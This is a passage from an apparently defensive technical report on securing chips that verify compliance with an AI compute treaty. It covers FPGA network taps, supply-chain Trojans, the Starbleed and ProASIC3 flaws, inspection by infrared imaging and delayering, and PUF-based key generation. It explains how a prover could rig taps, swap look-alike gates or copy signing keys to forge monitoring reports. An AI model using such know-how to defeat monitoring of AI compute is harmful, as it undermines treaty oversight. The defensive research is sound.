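Cankaya and colleagues rely on the first step when they call FPGAs inherently more secure against supply chain attacks. Suppose a saboteur alters 1,000 of a chip's 522,720 lookup tables, and a network tap uses one table to signal that two hashes match. If the design software places that table at random, it has about a 0.2% chance of landing on an altered one. If every device gets its own placement, the saboteur would hit about two devices in a thousand without knowing which ones.

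Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for some or all of a guarantee processor's logic. They point out that anyone can audit a published configuration. An FPGA's uniform structure may also make physical changes easier to spot, as with the gate arrays proposed for split fabrication.

### Where the argument weakens

If the two states publish the tap's design and name the FPGA model, the factory will know what to attack in the next batch, though not where it will sit. The states could avoid this by using chips made before anyone had specified the tap, which is the reasoning behind the warhead detector with a 1970s processor. Vendors often sell the same FPGA for more than a decade, so older stock exists, but inspectors would have to confirm its age.

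A saboteur could also attack the fixed parts of the chip, which random placement does not protect. Cankaya and colleagues mention the fixed position of inputs and outputs only as a limited exception, but it is a serious one for a network tap because all the traffic passes through the transceivers. The prover chooses much of that traffic, so it could send a secret pattern that triggers a rigged transceiver to replace the data before the chip hashes it. A rigged configuration engine could accept a whole new bitstream on a secret command, so the saboteur would not need to know where anything was in the old one.

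Random purchasing works only if the seller cannot tell who the buyer is. An intelligence service that learned which shipment was going to a treaty body could swap the chips on the way. Buying through many small dealers would hide the buyer better but increase the risk of counterfeits.

The third step depends on the vendor's software. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2024) notes that such software is typically closed and that engineers cannot easily tell whether a bitstream matches the source. A compromised version could add a circuit, or place important cells where a saboteur expects them. If both states ran the same compromised version, their bitstreams could match even though both were wrong.

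Someone could also replace a sound configuration later. Puschner, Ender and Becker (2024) find that bitstream encryption and authentication are often inadequate, and recommend FPGAs as the basis for trust only where users can reliably rule out manipulation of the bitstream. Cankaya wants a tap with fixed logic and no software, and an FPGA meets that description only as long as nobody can load another bitstream.

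### Two documented weaknesses

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Microsemi sold to military and other customers. They extracted a secret key by measuring the chip's power use while sending commands to its test port. According to their paper, the key unlocked undocumented functions that let an attacker read or change a protected configuration.

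Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said that the chips contained a factory test facility, which it disabled before shipping, and that it could not confirm the claims without more technical detail. The paper gave no evidence that a factory had added anything, though some press stories blamed China. Robert Graham, an American security researcher, thought a leftover debugging function was the more likely explanation. A treaty party would have reason to worry either way, because the functions were in a fixed part of the chip that customers could not reconfigure.

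Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* explains Starbleed, a 2020 flaw in Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs. When a chip fails to start, a recovery feature takes an address from the encrypted bitstream and puts it in a register that outsiders can read. An attacker can modify the encrypted file so that the feature fetches another part of the bitstream instead. By repeating this, the attacker gets the chip to decrypt the whole file one word at a time, without learning the key. The discoverers, Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar, also showed that an attacker could make the chip accept an altered bitstream.

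Xilinx acknowledged the flaw and stressed that an attacker needs close access to the device. It said its newer UltraScale+ chips did not have the problem. No update can repair the older chips, because the fault is in the silicon. The discoverers suggested a workaround that would erase the key when an attack began, but Andrew Huang, the designer of Baochip, found he could defeat this workaround by leaving one command out of the malicious file.

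Reading the configuration would do little harm if the treaty parties had already published it. Loading a false configuration would be much worse, and the prover has the access that Xilinx described because the tap is in its building.

### Defences

The two states could randomise the placement on each device and change it regularly. The hashes would stay the same, so the other side's checks would still work. But engineers would have to verify each new bitstream, and the fixed parts would stay where they were.

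**Open tools.** Volunteers have worked out the bitstream formats of some FPGAs, including Xilinx's 7-series and several models from Lattice, and written free software for them. Cahill and colleagues use open tools to translate a finished bitstream back into a list of gates and connections, then use commercial software to check whether that list is equivalent to the source. On several test circuits, this exposed malicious changes that they had introduced during compilation. Open support is much less complete for the newer chips that a fast tap needs.

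**Duplicated logic.** Petrie and Aarne suggest using different configurations that perform the same function, so that a Trojan that affects one is unlikely to affect another. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a tap needs about 66,000 lookup tables to hash a 400-gigabit link, so three versions of that size would use 38% of the 522,720-table chip. All three would still receive their data from the same transceivers, so a Trojan there could affect all of them.

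FPGAs from different makers would each have their own transceivers and configuration engine, and optical splitters could send the same light to each. Petrie and Aarne propose three guarantee processors that decide by majority vote. A single rigged chip then could not stop the system by disagreeing, as it could in a pair.

The states could also publish the layout of the FPGA. Free generators such as OpenFPGA, from the University of Utah, and FABulous, from the University of Manchester, produce the cells and wiring, and researchers have had chips made from their output on SkyWater's open 130 nm process. These chips have been small. One had roughly a thousand lookup tables, while a single fast hashing core needs about 5,500. They would also lack fast transceivers, so it would be more realistic to use an open FPGA only for signing hashes.

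### What an ordinary buyer can verify

Even a perfect bitstream runs on silicon that somebody else made. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) reviewed the published methods of detecting and preventing Trojans in that silicon and concluded that none was feasible for end users such as energy companies to use themselves, so they must trust the vendor.

Many of the methods need the maker's cooperation. Some require extra monitoring circuits in the design, and others require a chip already known to be free of Trojans. A laser technique can reveal dormant circuits without either, but the laboratory has to take the FPGA off its board and often open its package. Another method uses the chip's own temperature sensors, but it takes its baseline from the chip under test, so it could miss a Trojan that was there from the start.

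The study reviewed existing research and tested no chips. Its conclusion also applies less strongly to a government, which can afford a laser laboratory and destroy samples. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues accept that a few buyers may have the resources and influence to oversee a supplier, but a state would have little influence over a vendor in its rival's country. A vendor that changed its production for a treaty would also learn which chips were meant for the treaty.

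### Who makes FPGAs

Cankaya's rule of trusting only domestically made chips applies even to the FPGAs that military users already get from specially secured supply chains. Both the United States and China have several FPGA companies. The process nodes below are approximate and don't cover some older products.

| Company | Home | Process nodes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD (formerly Xilinx) | United States | 28, 20, 16 and 7 nm |
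| Altera | United States | 14 and 10 nm |
| Lattice | United States | 40, 28 and 16 nm |
| Microchip (formerly Microsemi) | United States | 130, 65 and 28 nm |
| Gowin | China | 55 and 22 nm |
| Pango | China | 40 and 28 nm |
| Anlogic | China | 55 and 28 nm |
| Fudan Microelectronics | China | 65 and 28 nm |
| NanoXplore | France | 65 and 28 nm |
| Cologne Chip | Germany | 28 nm |

American companies often have their FPGAs made abroad. TSMC makes most of AMD's in Taiwan, and Microchip also relies largely on Taiwanese foundries. Altera is the main exception, because Intel makes its newer chips, partly in the United States. The United States could therefore probably equip its own taps with domestically made chips, though it would have fewer suppliers to choose from than there are American FPGA companies.

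Some Chinese vendors have also used Taiwanese foundries, but SMIC can make chips at 28 nm. Transceiver speed is a harder problem for China. Most of its 28 nm FPGAs handle around 13 Gb/s per lane, enough for a 10-gigabit connection but not for the 25 Gb/s lanes of a typical 100-gigabit link. Importing faster chips would bring back the problem of trust. It could also require an American licence, since US export rules restrict FPGAs whose transceivers can together send 500 Gb/s or more.

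The two European companies could supply a third chip for voting. Cologne Chip's FPGAs come from the GlobalFoundries plant in Dresden and work with open tools, but they are small and have slow transceivers.

### Precursor

Huang's Precursor is a pocket-sized computer for secure communication, and the most thorough public attempt to build trust on an FPGA. It grew out of his experience building an earlier open-source laptop, which made him "acutely aware of how little we could trust anything", as he writes in Bunnie Studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*. He argues that publishing a chip's masks would not help without a practical way to check that the chip matches them. Black Hat Europe's *Precursor* (2020) summarises his view that a trusted factory is not enough either, because couriers and customs inspectors also handle the goods.

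Precursor, a mobile development kit, has no conventional processor. Its owner loads a processor design into a Xilinx Spartan 7 FPGA, which sits beside a smaller Lattice FPGA, according to Hackaday's *bunnies betrusted makes first appearance as mobile fpga based soc development kit* (2020). Precursor's designer, Huang, chose an FPGA so that owners could build and inspect the processor with readily available tools and repair it when someone found a flaw. He relies on random placement of the logic to guard against backdoors in the silicon.

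The device arrives unsealed, because a factory seal would stop the owner from inspecting the board. After the inspection, the owner has the device generate its own key, snaps a metal lid over the sensitive parts and pours in epoxy. The owner then places a scrap of tissue paper with a drawing they made into the wet epoxy, so that a replacement seal would look different.

Huang picked the 7-series partly because researchers had studied it for years, down to the individual gates of its encryption engine, and had reported no law enforcement backdoor or hidden key store. But he writes that the lack of a known exploit should never be taken for strong security. He also regards resistance to physical tampering as largely unsolved. Because of Starbleed, Precursor's resistance depends on the strength of the glue, and a well-prepared laboratory could extract the secrets of a stolen device within hours.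 The attack would damage the device, so the owner would probably notice.

A treaty tap would be harder to secure than a Precursor in its owner's pocket. The Precursor's owner wants it to work as designed, but the prover, whose building houses the tap, may not want the tap to.

### FPGA or dedicated chip for a network tap

A dedicated chip has a speed advantage over an FPGA only when the two are made on similar processes. Comparing them at 90 nm, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto (2007) found that circuits built from an FPGA's logic cells took up about 35 times as much area as dedicated ones, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power while switching. But a buyer can get an FPGA made on a much newer process than a treaty chip would use. One SHA-3 core on a 28 nm FPGA hashes about 34 Gb/s, according to Cankaya and colleagues, so twelve cores are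 enough for a 400-gigabit link. The dedicated 130 nm chip needed 45 cores, and a 65 nm one needed nine.

Twelve cores could also keep up with an entire data centre's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second in a very wasteful format, would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second.

The FPGA's larger advantage is its fast transceivers, which a 130 nm chip cannot match. AMD's Kintex KU15P, the model Cankaya and colleagues use for their estimate, reads lanes of up to about 33 Gb/s. That is fast enough for a 100-gigabit link but not for a modern 400-gigabit link, whose lanes run at 50 or 100 Gb/s. Newer FPGAs can read those lanes, and companies already sell FPGA network cards and taps for links of 10 to 400 Gb/s. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA taps to record the exact time of trades.

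The choice between an FPGA and the 130 nm chip for a tap at the edge of a data centre should not depend on power use. An FPGA board typically draws tens of watts and the 130 nm chip's hashing cores an estimated 3.6 watts, but a single rack of AI servers can draw more than 100,000 watts.

On price, the answer depends on the number of devices. Cankaya and colleagues put the KU15P at about $4,000, or less in volume. Suppose a dedicated chip cost $5 million to design, test and prepare for production, and then $50 per copy. The two options would cost the same at

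5,000,000 ÷ (4,000 − 50) ≈ 1,270 devices

The FPGA would be cheaper below that number. The figures for the dedicated chip are only illustrative and leave out the transceiver chips it would probably need.

An FPGA is clearly faster to deploy than a dedicated chip. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, while the German HEP security chip took about a year and a half to reach working silicon. Off-the-shelf boards would still need some engineering. In his June 2026 draft, Cankaya knew of no commercial product that hashes network traffic in this way, and nobody had yet built the part that rewrites packet headers in FPGA logic. Much of the hashing logic written for an FPGA would also work in a dedicated chip, so the two states could start with FPGAs and replace them once a foundry had delivered something simpler to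 inspect.

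## Whether inspection can find what a factory has added

If inspectors could reliably check a finished chip against its design, it would matter much less who made it. A state could buy verification chips from its rival and examine a sample. Cankaya thinks inspection of complex chips will never be reliable enough for this, but Flashbots, in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, calls a verifiable supply chain "within reach". Experiments since 2023 partly settle this disagreement, at least for chips made on mature nodes.

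### Electrical tests and side channels

The cheapest check is to run the chip and see whether it works correctly. Manufacturers test almost every chip through a scan chain, an extra path linking the chip's registers (the small stores that hold bits between steps). A machine loads a pattern of bits, runs the logic and reads out the result. As Huang explains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, this works well for finding accidental defects but badly for finding sabotage. The number of possible patterns doubles with every register, so nobody can try them all. A Trojan, or hidden malicious circuit, can also detect that a scan is under way and produce correct outputs until it ends. Manufacturers usually keep the test patterns secret and often disable the chain before sale, but a treaty could forbid both practices.

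In side-channel comparison, inspectors look for a Trojan's physical effects by comparing a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions with those of a chip they know to be clean. But a small Trojan's effects can be indistinguishable from the random variation between untampered chips. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (Huang, 2026) estimates that a few kilobytes of hidden memory in Huang's Baochip would change its power use by no more than normal manufacturing tolerances do.

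If the masks contained a Trojan, inspectors would have no clean chip for comparison. They could delayer a few chips to check the masks and, if the masks were sound, use other chips from the same batch as references. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) proposes an electromagnetic check that needs no reference chip.

Neither kind of test damages the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) recommend running both routinely because they are cheap, but only alongside physical inspection, since they would miss a Trojan with a rare enough trigger.

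### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes how to use this to photograph a chip without harming it. Huang shines infrared light through the back of the chip, and a digital camera without its usual infrared filter records the light reflected from the lowest metal layer. This works on a chip already mounted on its circuit board, so an inspector can check the same chip that a data centre will use. The package must leave the back of the silicon bare and preferably polished, which the designers of a treaty chip could specify.

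Huang later built a machine that photographs a whole chip in minutes. The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about one micrometre (1,000 nm). He thinks an inspector using these pictures has a reasonable chance of counting all the gates on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, and the inspector could miss a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). On either chip, the pictures show little of the wiring above the gates.

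Huang therefore combines the photographs with a scan chain test. A Trojan needs extra gates to fake correct answers during a scan, and the photographs limit how many it can have. A simple scan may be enough at 130 nm, but at 22 nm the test has to be so complicated that faking it would take dozens of gates. Huang would like a mathematical proof of how much logic a saboteur could hide from a given test, but he didn't have one when he described the machine, and his software for counting gates was unfinished.

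Infrared pictures are particularly good at revealing hidden memory. Without them, a saboteur could hide several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence of commands. In pictures of the 22 nm Baochip, Huang could count the memory blocks and the columns in each block, though not the rows. He concludes that at most a few dozen bytes could escape notice, and only if the saboteur could customise the memory inside the factory. That is very little space for a Trojan's program, but a secret copy of a 256-bit key needs only 32 bytes.

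### Delayering

An electron microscope can show individual transistors only at an exposed surface, so the laboratory has to strip away the chip's layers (delayering), which destroys it. Delayering can show that the factory added nothing to a sampled chip, but the chips installed in data centres cannot have been examined this way.

X-ray ptychography, which builds a three-dimensional image from scattered X-rays, can show the transistors without destroying the chip. But it needs an X-ray source the size of a building, and Huang says it takes about three hours to image 20 cubic micrometres. An inspector would also have to send the chip to one of the few suitable laboratories and trust everyone who handled it on the way.

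### The four-node experiment

The best evidence on delayering comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. A red team simulated sabotage by altering the layout files instead of the chips, so that each file differed from its chip at ten random places. In four of these places, the chip had a logic gate where the file had only filler, the dummy cells that occupy unused space. In the other six, the chip had a different gate from the one in the file.

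A blue team then looked for the differences. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip with a computer-controlled milling machine and choline hydroxide, an etching chemical. It photographed the exposed underside of the gates with an electron microscope. Software matched the photographs to the layout file, searched the supposed filler for vias (vertical connections), which show up as bright dots, and compared each gate with a reference picture of that gate type.

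| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added gates | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced gates | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
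| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three replaced gates on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, 161 of which Puschner and colleagues attributed to dust or debris. In a treaty inspection, each false alarm could start a dispute. Imaging a second chip would resolve many of the false alarms, because an alteration in the masks would reappear, while dust would not land in the same place twice.

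The examined areas were small. At the 90 nm chip's rate of about 16 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need about 17 days to examine a network tap chip 5 mm square.

The experiment was also easier than a real inspection in some ways. The red team picked its changes at random and did not alter any doping, whereas a saboteur would look for the changes that are hardest to see. The photographs showed the gates but not the upper wiring, where a dishonest factory could reroute a signal.

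### Gates that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment, reanalyzed its photographs to see whether better images would have prevented the misses. They reduced each type of gate to the pattern of its vias, averaged over 50 examples to remove noise. They used these patterns to find all 24 replaced gates, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms fell to 30 at 90 nm and 91 at 28 nm, but rose slightly to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they exceeded 5,000, because the software misclassified bright specks as vias.

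A perfect score on 24 changes leaves some doubt, because a method that missed 12% of such changes would still find all 24 about one time in 20.

Dorschel's team then considered which gates a clever saboteur would swap. They compared every pair of gates that had the same width but did different jobs, using the score

similarity = vias that match ÷ all the different vias in the two gates

If two gates have 16 different vias in total and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nm, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. At 65 nm the closest pair scored 0.97.

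Most of these look-alikes give opposite outputs for the same inputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. A buffer passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter flips it. A saboteur can swap a gate for its look-alike without moving a wire. Dorschel's team tried this on the layout of a small processor and needed only two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, to give every program access to protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered processors.

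Their Trojan was always active, so someone might notice it as soon as a program opened memory that should have been closed to it. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need many more swaps. In a network tap, a prover or verifier who recalculated the hashes would easily notice a swap that changed them. Swaps are more dangerous in circuits whose output neither side can predict, such as the random number generator.

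Some pairs of gates have identical via patterns, so even sharper photographs of the same kind would not reveal a swap between them. Designers can prevent these swaps by using neither gate in each pair. In the 28 nm processor, banning all five pairs increased the area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. Engineers would have to measure both increases again for a tap, because its hashing circuit contains a much higher proportion of XOR gates than a processor does.

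Inspection can also miss a swap between two gates that look alike. At 65 nm, Dorschel's method missed up to about a fifth of the swaps in eight of the ten most similar pairs, and about half in the other two. Inspectors could reduce these errors by averaging images of the same gate from several chips, if the change was made in the masks and therefore appears in all of them.

### Altered doping and analogue Trojans

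Altered doping is harder to see than a swapped gate. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a factory could build a Trojan by changing only the doping. Huang writes that such changes would be invisible to IRIS, X-ray ptychography and electron microscopes, and Cankaya mostly agrees.

Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues responded to Becker in 2014 with a way to make differences in doping visible under an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues accept that this technique could even tell some of the look-alike gates apart. But they expect that getting uniformly good images across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive, and they suggest using the technique only when the cost is justified.

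A signing chip with tens of thousands of transistors might be such a case. Inspectors could also concentrate on the few circuits where altered doping would do the most damage. Huang adds that Becker's targets had no defences against Trojans. He thinks built-in self-tests could force a saboteur to add enough logic for an infrared camera to detect.

A2, a Trojan that researchers presented in 2016, is a small analogue circuit. It responds to gradual changes in voltage as well as to ones and zeros, so ordinary digital tests are unlikely to expose it. Dorschel's team cites it as a Trojan small enough to escape conventional optical inspection too, but Baker and colleagues conclude from the same research that delayering selected parts of a chip may reveal even analogue Trojans. The blue team's success in finding added gates partly supports this conclusion, since A2 also adds parts to the chip, but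 none of the 40 hidden changes was an analogue circuit.

### Faster delayering and machine learning

Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and a treaty body might not want to wait months for a result. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work. To examine ten layers, a laboratory could take ten copies of the chip, strip each down to a different layer and image all ten at once. It could also process several sampled chips at the same time, or scan each layer with many electron beams. Some mask-writing machines already use 260,000 beams each. The laboratory could save more time by scanning only the chip's most sensitive parts.

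These shortcuts require more equipment and destroy more chips. Spreading the layers over ten copies is also reliable only if the copies are identical, as they should be when the Trojan is in the masks. If only one copy had been altered, the laboratory would see the change only if it happened to strip that copy to the right layer.

Inspectors then have to show that the layout performs the agreed function and nothing else. They can work backwards from the images to a circuit diagram or rerun the design software. Baker and colleagues note that running the software for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and that the result may vary from run to run. A small chip on a mature node would need far less computing.

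Machine learning may speed up image comparison. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes SEM2GDS, a system that turns electron microscope images into a layout file. Such systems need large numbers of images for training, and a single organisation would struggle to delayer and photograph enough chips at every node. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their images.

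Two rival states could train a shared detector this way, but either might supply misleading examples to make it overlook a particular Trojan. The via patterns that Dorschel's team used look more suitable for a treaty because both sides can repeat the calculation and see which vias caused an alarm.

### What the results imply for node and maker

The results favour mature nodes, since the 28 nm library had the most look-alike gates and produced all three misses. But the 40 nm library had fewer close matches than the 65 nm library, so the foundry's choice of gate shapes matters too. Dorschel's team tested only one library per node and none at 130 nm. With an open design kit, engineers could calculate the similarity scores from the foundry's files and reject a library with too many look-alikes before ordering any chips.

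For a small signing or hashing chip made at 130 nm, inspection is probably good enough to make some otherwise unacceptable manufacturers acceptable. A neutral or jointly supervised foundry would have trouble adding gates unnoticed, especially if the design avoided cells that look alike. Relying on inspection alone for chips from a rival's unsupervised factory would be much riskier, because the factory could alter the doping, and no laboratory has published a search of a complete chip for such changes.

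Checking the masks would close part of this gap. Two gates with different functions must differ somewhere in their structure, even if their vias look the same from behind, so comparing all the masks with the layout should reveal a swap. Inspectors could then use delayering mainly to confirm that the factory had printed from the approved masks.

Destructive sampling gives the prover little protection against a single altered device. Infrared photography is the only imaging method described here that inspectors could practically use on every chip, and it would not show altered doping or a rerouted upper wire. A prover that did not trust the maker would still have to monitor everything the chip sent out.

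The evidence is much less encouraging for guarantee processors on advanced nodes. The experiments went no smaller than 28 nm, and Dorschel's team expects gates to become even harder to distinguish at smaller sizes. These processors would also contain far more logic to check.

Ilhan and colleagues advise protecting the most critical chips most strictly. A treaty body with a limited inspection budget could follow this advice by photographing every signing chip, delayering some from each wafer and searching their most sensitive circuits for altered doping. Electrical tests and occasional delayering could be enough for a sensor that only measures a rack's power use.

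### A public test between rival teams

Nobody has measured how often inspectors would find a Trojan that a skilled opponent had carefully placed. An American team and a Chinese team could measure this by each making several versions of a simple 130 nm chip, some clean and some altered. They would exchange the finished chips and layouts without revealing which chips were altered. With real chips, the teams could hide changes in the upper wiring and the doping, which the 2023 experiment did not include. A shared production run would keep the price down, although the foundry would have to agree to alter the doping.

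The teams would need to hide many changes to learn much from a good result. If the inspectors found all 40 of 40, they could still be missing as many as 7% of changes, at 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate was below 1% would take about 300 changes with none missed, though one chip could contain dozens of them. The clean chips would show how often inspectors raised false alarms. Both teams should examine some of the same chips, to see whether American and Chinese laboratories reached the same verdict.

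*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to make 7 nm layouts resistant to Trojans, and three experts tried to insert Trojans anyway. Even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest took place entirely before fabrication, so it tested how hard it is to design a layout that leaves a saboteur no opening. It did not test how well inspectors can search a finished chip.

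A bad result at 130 nm would be a strong argument against sharing any chip whose production both sides had not supervised. A good result would be less conclusive, because an intelligence agency would probably not reveal its best methods in a public contest. Aarne and Petrie suggest a continuing programme that would give security researchers randomly selected devices to try known and new attacks on. The programme could test methods that nobody had thought of or been willing to reveal at the time of the contest.

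## Who holds the secret keys

A verification chip signs each report with a private key, and the other side checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone with a copy of the private key can therefore forge reports, even if the chip has no flaws. A prover with a copy could train a forbidden model and send a signed report that its cluster was idle, and a verifier with one could invent a violation and show other countries the signed evidence.

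Inspectors cannot detect that a secret key has been copied. As Flashbots points out, copying a key need not leave any mark on the chip, whereas a Trojan is always a physical object.

### The Gemalto case

Gemalto, a French-Dutch company, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Each card holds a secret key, and the phone company needs the same key to recognise the card and encrypt calls. SIM makers therefore wrote keys into cards and sent copies to the phone companies.

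In February 2015 the news site The Intercept, citing documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, reported that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into Gemalto's network and stolen keys. According to Statewatch's *The Great SIM Heist*, the agencies had searched employees' emails for people who might have access to the systems that generated the keys. The digital rights group EFF quotes The Intercept's explanation that the agencies could use the keys to listen to calls without a warrant, leave no trace on the phone company's network and decrypt calls recorded earlier.

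Six days later, Gemalto (2015) conceded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010: in June someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July someone sent a customer emails from fake Gemalto addresses with a malicious attachment. But the company denied a massive theft of SIM keys, saying it kept them on separate networks. It said the spies had tried to intercept keys on their way to phone companies, and that its secure transfer system would have stopped them in all but rare cases. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents, including a Somali one that reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

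Outside experts doubted that anyone could investigate such an intrusion properly in six days. Gemalto had also claimed that stolen keys would not expose calls on 3G and 4G networks. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green replied that no encryption withstands the theft of its key. The number of keys the agencies took from Gemalto itself remains disputed.

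Nobody needed to alter a SIM card in either account. A treaty chip can avoid the step that Gemalto considered the weakest, because public-key signatures do not require a second copy of the private key, and only the public key has to leave the chip. But this helps only if the private key has never existed anywhere else.

### Three ways to give a chip its secret

In key loading, the factory generates the key on its own computer and writes it into the chip, often by burning eFuses. Whoever runs that computer can keep a copy, so Flashbots rejects this method. Loading is still reasonable where each side installs its own chip, because a verifier that makes its chip at home can load the key there.

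A circuit on the chip turns electrical noise into random numbers and stores one as the key. Flashbots suggests wiring the storage so that only this circuit can write to it, and only after the chip has disabled every other way of reading the circuit's output. The chip can also wait to generate its key until both states are present, so that nobody who handled it earlier could have copied the key. Storage is the weak point because a fuse burned to store the key is large enough for an attacker to find and read. Antifuses and resistive memory may hide a key better, but researchers want more evidence on their security.

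A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the secret key each time the chip starts, using tiny physical differences left by manufacturing. The chip therefore stores no key while it is off. However, those differences exist from the day the chip is made, so someone who handled the chip earlier might have been able to switch it on and read them.

Flashbots prefers combining a random number generator with a physical unclonable function (PUF). For example, the chip could generate its signing key at random and store it encrypted under a second key from the PUF. A thief who read the memory would still need the PUF's secret to decrypt the signing key.

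### How a PUF recovers the same key

The most common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found in most chips. Each SRAM cell has two halves, and whichever switches on first holds the other off. The halves are never exactly equal, so most cells favour either 0 or 1 at power-up, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. In a cell whose halves are nearly equal, heat or electrical noise can change the result. A single wrong bit would produce a completely different key, so the chip has to correct any errors before it generates the key.

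Suppose engineers first record five cells as 1 0 0 1 1. The secret is the value of the first cell. The chip stores four public helper bits, 1 1 0 0, which record whether each of the other cells differs from the first.

At the next start the first cell flips, and the chip reads 0 0 0 1 1. The helper bits show that the second and third cells should differ from the first, and that the fourth and fifth should match it. Since the second and third read 0 and the fourth and fifth read 1, all four imply that the first should be 1. Only the first cell's own reading implies 0, so the chip recovers the correct value by a majority of four to one.

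The opposite pattern, 0 1 1 0 0, would have given the same helper bits, so someone who reads them cannot tell whether the secret is 0 or 1, provided both patterns were equally likely. But the five cells held five bits of secret information, and publishing the helper bits reveals four bits of that information.

If each cell has a 10% chance of flipping, the vote goes wrong when at least three cells flip:

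10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

A 128-bit key would need 128 such groups, and at least one would fail in about two out of three starts. Practical designs therefore use stronger codes. Gao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices*, measured 16,384 cells on each of 23 small processors at temperatures from −15°C to 80°C. One of their designs uses nine blocks of 127 cells and can correct up to 27 flips in each block.

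| | One block | Nine blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cells | 127 | 1,143 |
| Public helper bits | 112 | 1,008 |
| Secret bits left | 15 | 135 |

The design uses up 88% of the cells' secrecy, but the remaining 135 bits are still far too many to guess. Gao's team calculates that the design would fail to recover the key about once in 6 million starts, which by their formula corresponds to a flip rate of just under 7%. At a flip rate of 10%, it would fail about once in 2,200 starts.

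Estimates of the flip rate vary. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) describes a scheme designed for flip rates of 15–25%, with a target of one failure in a billion. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) uses only very stable cells, so a code that corrects a single error is enough. Gao and colleagues also found that errors increase as the chip gets further from the temperature at which engineers recorded the pattern. Data centres keep their temperature fairly steady, so engineers could record the pattern at the chip's normal working temperature.

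Gao's processor took about 19 million clock cycles to correct the errors, which is less than a second at 25 MHz. A lighter version took 1.2 million cycles because a server did the correction. That version is unsuitable for a treaty chip because the server gets a copy of the key.

### Biased cells and altered helper data

The figure of 135 secret bits assumes that each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. If one value is more common, with probability *p*, a cautious estimate is

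secret bits left ≥ cells × −log₂ *p* − helper bits

Gao's cells were almost balanced, at 49.87%, which leaves about 131 bits. If 55% of the cells favoured one value, the formula would no longer guarantee any secrecy. The real loss is usually smaller, and Gao and colleagues cite an analysis showing that extra cells can compensate for a bias between 42% and 58%. If the bias is stronger, the chip has to even out the bits before using them. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) found that designers have to balance reliability against secrecy. On real circuit boards, settings that saved memory either failed too often or left too little of the key secret.

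A dishonest foundry could deliberately create bias by altering the doping so that chosen cells always start with values it knows. If it did this through the masks, the same cells would have the same values on every chip. The two states could detect this by comparing the startup patterns of a few dozen chips. They would have to destroy those chips afterward, since both sides would have seen the chips' secrets.

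The helper data can be public, but it should be protected from changes. An attacker who altered a few bits and saw whether the chip still recovered its key could learn something about the secret each time. Gao and colleagues say their code and decoding method resist such attacks. As a further precaution, both states could sign the helper data and have the chip reject any version without both signatures.

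### Enrolment with both states present

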